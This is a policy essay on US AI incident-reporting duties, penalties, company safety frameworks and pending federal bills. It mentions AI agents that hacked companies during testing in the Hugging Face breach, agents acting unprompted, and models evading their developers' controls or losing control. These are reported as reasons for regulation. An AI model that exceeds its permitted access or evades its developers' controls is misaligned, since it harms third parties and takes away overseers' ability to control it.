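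The task force has instead pointed to existing laws. Its vice-chair Scott Kupor said it would coordinate with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Those agencies have real powers, but most of the laws they enforce punish something other than failing to report:

- The main federal anti-hacking law generally requires intentional access. A developer whose agent broke into a company unprompted could reply that no person intended it.
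- The FTC can act if silence makes a company's public claims about safety misleading, but a company that claimed little would be harder to pursue.
- SEC rules can require disclosure if an incident matters to investors in a listed company. A false police tip probably would not.

Courts also have not settled how far developers or users are responsible for what AI agents do. An analyst at the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unclear whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

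Companies still have some reason to comply with the demand. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which has already subpoenaed two developers. The government can also withhold contracts or use its national-security powers. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, days after stating in another order that it did not intend to force companies to comply. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the June order as showing a willingness to use extraordinary powers over AI developers. A company might therefore report incidents to avoid antagonising officials, whatever the law requires.

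This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a statute. "Immediately" sets no deadline, and "incidents" could mean anything from a break-in to a failed form submission. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. Officials condemned delay, but no federal rule specifies whether two days would have been acceptable. Officials could also treat a favoured company more leniently, and a court would have no clear standard for judging their decision.

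The task force has until February 2027 to send its recommendations to the president. Stan reports that the reporting system Emil Michael is designing should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Unless Congress or an agency with the necessary authority makes that system mandatory, companies will decide what to send.

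### Sanctions other than fines

A daily penalty grows until the company reports the incident, while a single fine stays the same however long the company hides it. Current daily penalties are tiny, however, and don't cover unreported incidents. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for missing or false disclosure statements. If the penalty were $1 million a day and the chance of discovery were 40%, a company that faced a $20 million reporting cost would do better to report if it expected to hide the incident for more than 50 days. Daily penalties also need a clear starting date, which is hard to establish if the company disputes when it discovered the incident.

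An order to correct a fault suits a company that has reported honestly but has poor controls, because a fine would leave the fault in place. A court or regulator could require better monitoring, set dates for the work and punish any failure to complete it. But someone has to write a technically sensible order and check the result, and a contested lawsuit may outlast several generations of models.

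Suspending a model can cost far more than any fine in the state laws. In response to the June order on foreign users, Anthropic said it would disable the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. If they had brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, each day without them would have cost about $64 million at the revenue rate the company reported in May.

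Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, so the company could not easily address it. Suspension makes sense when a model is still causing harm, but as a punishment for late paperwork it would be so disproportionate that officials would rarely use it, so it would do little to deter companies. The EU can already restrict a model's access to the market, and some pending US bills would give federal officials similar powers.

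For an unreleased model, the equivalent is a halt to training or testing. In August a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused training of their most powerful models after the attack. A halt protects outsiders while engineers repair the controls, without taking a service away from customers.

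Civil liability compensates victims, whereas fines go to the state. The amount owed also rises with the harm. If an agent destroyed $80 million of a business's data, a 40% chance of discovery would add $32 million to the average cost of staying silent, enough to change the decision in the original example. Liability does little when nobody has a loss to claim, as with near misses, or when victims never learn whose agent attacked them.

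Private groups are also testing whether they can sue. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. That law normally lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for its own loss, so an organisation whose systems OpenAI's agents never touched may struggle to show it has a claim.

Authorities can sometimes punish the person who decided to hide an incident. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, partly for obstructing an FTC investigation that was already under way. The fines in the state AI laws fall on developers, not on individual managers. But because the FTC has inquiries into Anthropic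 and OpenAI, an executive who deliberately concealed relevant evidence from the agency could already face criminal charges.

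## How voluntary practices become legal duties

Much of what AI laws now require began as something companies chose to do. Anthropic published a framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own. In 2025, California made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and put them into practice. Legislators can turn a voluntary practice into a duty in several ways, some of which leave companies much more freedom than others.

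### Legal devices between a pledge and a command

California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it writes for itself. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, which tests to run, and how precisely to word its promises. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

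The company is also usually the first to interpret its own wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. A company that had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse.

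A law can leave companies less discretion by setting the minimum contents of a framework. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a federal bill of July 2026 that would also make large developers publish and follow a framework, but would have a Commerce Department official write the minimum requirements.

States can also accept compliance with someone else's rule in place of their own. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal standard then satisfies California's reporting duty for as long as it meets that standard. The developer can avoid writing two reports, but if it falls short of the federal standard, it breaks California law. Because the clause includes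 guidance documents, non-binding federal advice could become enforceable against developers that opt in. The clause covers only incident reporting, so those developers would still have to meet California's requirements for frameworks and risk summaries.

Legislators who expect AI to outpace their statute can let a regulator revise the details. Restrepo notes that the July bill would let officials adjust the thresholds by rule. Such changes make a company's duties less predictable, although companies can normally comment on a draft rule and challenge the final version in court. Anthropic's draft federal bill takes the opposite approach. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

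A duty can also depend on a condition, as incident reporting does. The revised FRONTIER Act would add several conditions that must be met before the government could intervene in a company's safety controls. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), an outside assessor could recommend a fix for a deficiency. If the company still didn't correct it, Commerce would have to notify the company and hold a hearing before ordering it to do so. A company that corrected the deficiency early would keep its choice of method and avoid an order, while one that delayed might release another model before the hearing.

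Conditions can also put pressure on the government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make a similar 30-day review mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would examine each covered model before release and could extend the review once, by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

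### Anthropic's two safety documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document alongside their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

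| | Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research; hacking ability only under observation | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, sabotage by AI and loss of control |
| Changes | At Anthropic's discretion | At Anthropic's discretion, with public reasons within 30 days |
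| Consequence of a breach | Bad publicity, and a possible federal claim of deception | The same, plus a state fine of up to $1 million |

California's law seems to have raised the minimum standard for AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers them. The law may not be the only cause of this change, because the EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, also covers hacking, and models' hacking abilities were improving quickly. The change was larger for companies that had no framework, since they now had to publish one.

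Having two documents also limits what the state can enforce. Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework does not list automated AI research, one of the main subjects of its voluntary policy. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, California would struggle to penalise the company for breaching its compliance framework. A company therefore has a reason to limit the compliance document to promises it is sure it can keep and to put more ambitious ones elsewhere.

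The fine alone is too small to explain much caution. If a company made 20 extra promises, each with a 5% annual chance of an accidental breach, it could expect about $1 million a year in fines, which is trivial for a developer of Anthropic's size. The lawsuits and headlines that follow a breach probably deter ambitious wording more than the fine does.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and public goals on which it would grade its own progress. Anthropic cited competition, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the strictest safeguards without other developers, rather than SB 53. Despite the timing, the law may not have prompted the change, because its penalty for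 breaching a framework did not clearly apply to a promise in the voluntary document.

Those reasons match the public-good problem. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks does little to solve it because each company chooses how much to promise. Only a common requirement would assure a cautious developer that its competitors had to pause too.

The law appears to have raised the minimum standard and encouraged companies to place their boldest promises where the state can't easily enforce them. Anthropic's documents offer much weaker evidence that the law reduced the number of such promises.

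### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make these practices mandatory nationwide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act as the three most serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists these three, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October, none of which is law.

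| Proposal | Main duties | Reporting deadline | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Ongoing independent assessment of the biggest spenders | 72 hours in the July text | Commerce could block dangerous models | Keeps state laws that protect at least as much | Rep. Lori Trahan published an outline on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation and government approval before release | No deadline reported | Commerce could refuse approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
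| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, testing by government evaluators | No deadline announced | Commerce could block release or issue emergency orders | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to stop a system; report incidents | 15 days | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | No override reported | In a House committee since July |
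| Anthropic's October draft | Testing, publication of findings, independent evaluation | 72 hours for evaluators who find an imminent risk | Commerce would have to ask a federal judge | Overrides state frontier AI laws | Not introduced |

The revised FRONTIER Act would also make a recent voluntary practice compulsory: embedding outside evaluators in companies. Under the outline Kasanmascheff describes, developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI over 36 months would have to admit on-site assessors and let them examine internal models and question staff. Developers would at first choose their own assessors, subject to independence standards. Once Commerce had licensed enough assessors, it would choose them instead, so a company could no longer pick the most lenient one.

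The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing the government's own evaluators inside companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if the president signed it on 1 March 2027, companies would not face them until September 2028. The emergency powers would be available almost immediately.

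The AI Kill Switch Act has the heaviest stated daily penalties for ordinary violations, at up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order. By the second day, a company's fines could exceed New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is how that breach began. The July FRONTIER text would probably have covered the breach, because it required a report whenever a developer lost control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

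Some lawmakers still favour voluntary reporting. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would combine a framework for testing models before deployment with a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether federal law should override state law

The FRONTIER Act has changed most in its treatment of state law. A broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill narrowed the override to state laws on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would still have displaced the central duties in California, New York and Illinois law. The November outline would override only weaker state rules.

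If the federal deadline were 72 hours, the July bill would have stopped New York from shortening its own to 24 hours, but the November outline would allow it. Under either proposal, the federal deadline would presumably override California's 15-day deadline. Whole laws would be harder to compare than deadlines. A state law might allow more time for reports than the federal law but protect whistleblowers better, so Congress would need to specify whether officials should compare the laws provision by provision.

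The administration wants much more federal control. It argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so one large state's rules can affect customers everywhere.

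The White House has also intervened in state legislatures. In February it told a Republican leader in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Its Republican author later joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack state laws.

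SB 53's equivalence clause shows that a state can reduce duplicate reporting while keeping its own law, because California's reporting duty would still exist if the federal rule disappeared. By contrast, the July FRONTIER bill did not make its override of state law depend on the federal duties surviving in court, so a judge could have struck down some of those duties and left the states unable to replace them.

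### The arguments over binding rules

The Trump administration has largely preferred industry-led safeguards for incident reporting and safety testing, as Tam explains in *United States*. Companies can change such safeguards within weeks, and officials can request them without first settling every technical question. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump argued that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

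The flexibility argument is better than the bankruptcy argument, at least for reporting duties, which cost large developers little. But a voluntary system can also weaken within weeks. Gottheimer also argues that government reviews of models should be compulsory because outside testers, though they can help developers, lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

Trade associations object to mandates that are too vague to follow. For example, a developer with a duty to prevent "unreasonable" risks may not know what the duty requires until a court decides, after an accident, that it did too little. Penalties make this worse because a cautious company may abandon a useful project that the law would have allowed. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council still supported the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial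 Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). That draft would have imposed federal duties on the largest developers while protecting them from differing state rules on how they build models.

Safety groups judge a federal bill partly by how much state law it would override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June override but supported the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed it in July, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

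These groups want binding rules because a company under competitive pressure can withdraw a promise just when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

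Some safety researchers doubt that even binding evaluations would work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. In an essay described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they warn that approving models one at a time could therefore give risky companies an official seal of approval. This criticism applies much more to licensing than to incident reporting, since officials can require an account of what happened without having to predict what will happen next.

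Developers have supported some duties while trying to limit the government's discretion. Anthropic's October draft would allow a federal judge to stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

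Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government's June order had kept its most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks. Its draft would require officials to present detailed evidence to a court. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension might cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that nothing in the draft required the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law.

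On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much stronger legislation. According to Common Dreams, his proposals included risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in companies. Amodei also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Bullock agreed with many of these ideas but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained almost none of them. As a test, he proposed writing the bill Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

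Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan shift attention away from developers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

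On this reasoning, money spent on a hospital's backups may protect patients better than another rule for developers. If an agent deletes the hospital's records, good backups will help even if nobody learns who was running the agent, or if the developer is outside the reach of American law. But hospitals still need reports to know which attacks to prepare for, and resilience works less well against irreversible harms.

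Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Senate Democrats will normally need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.
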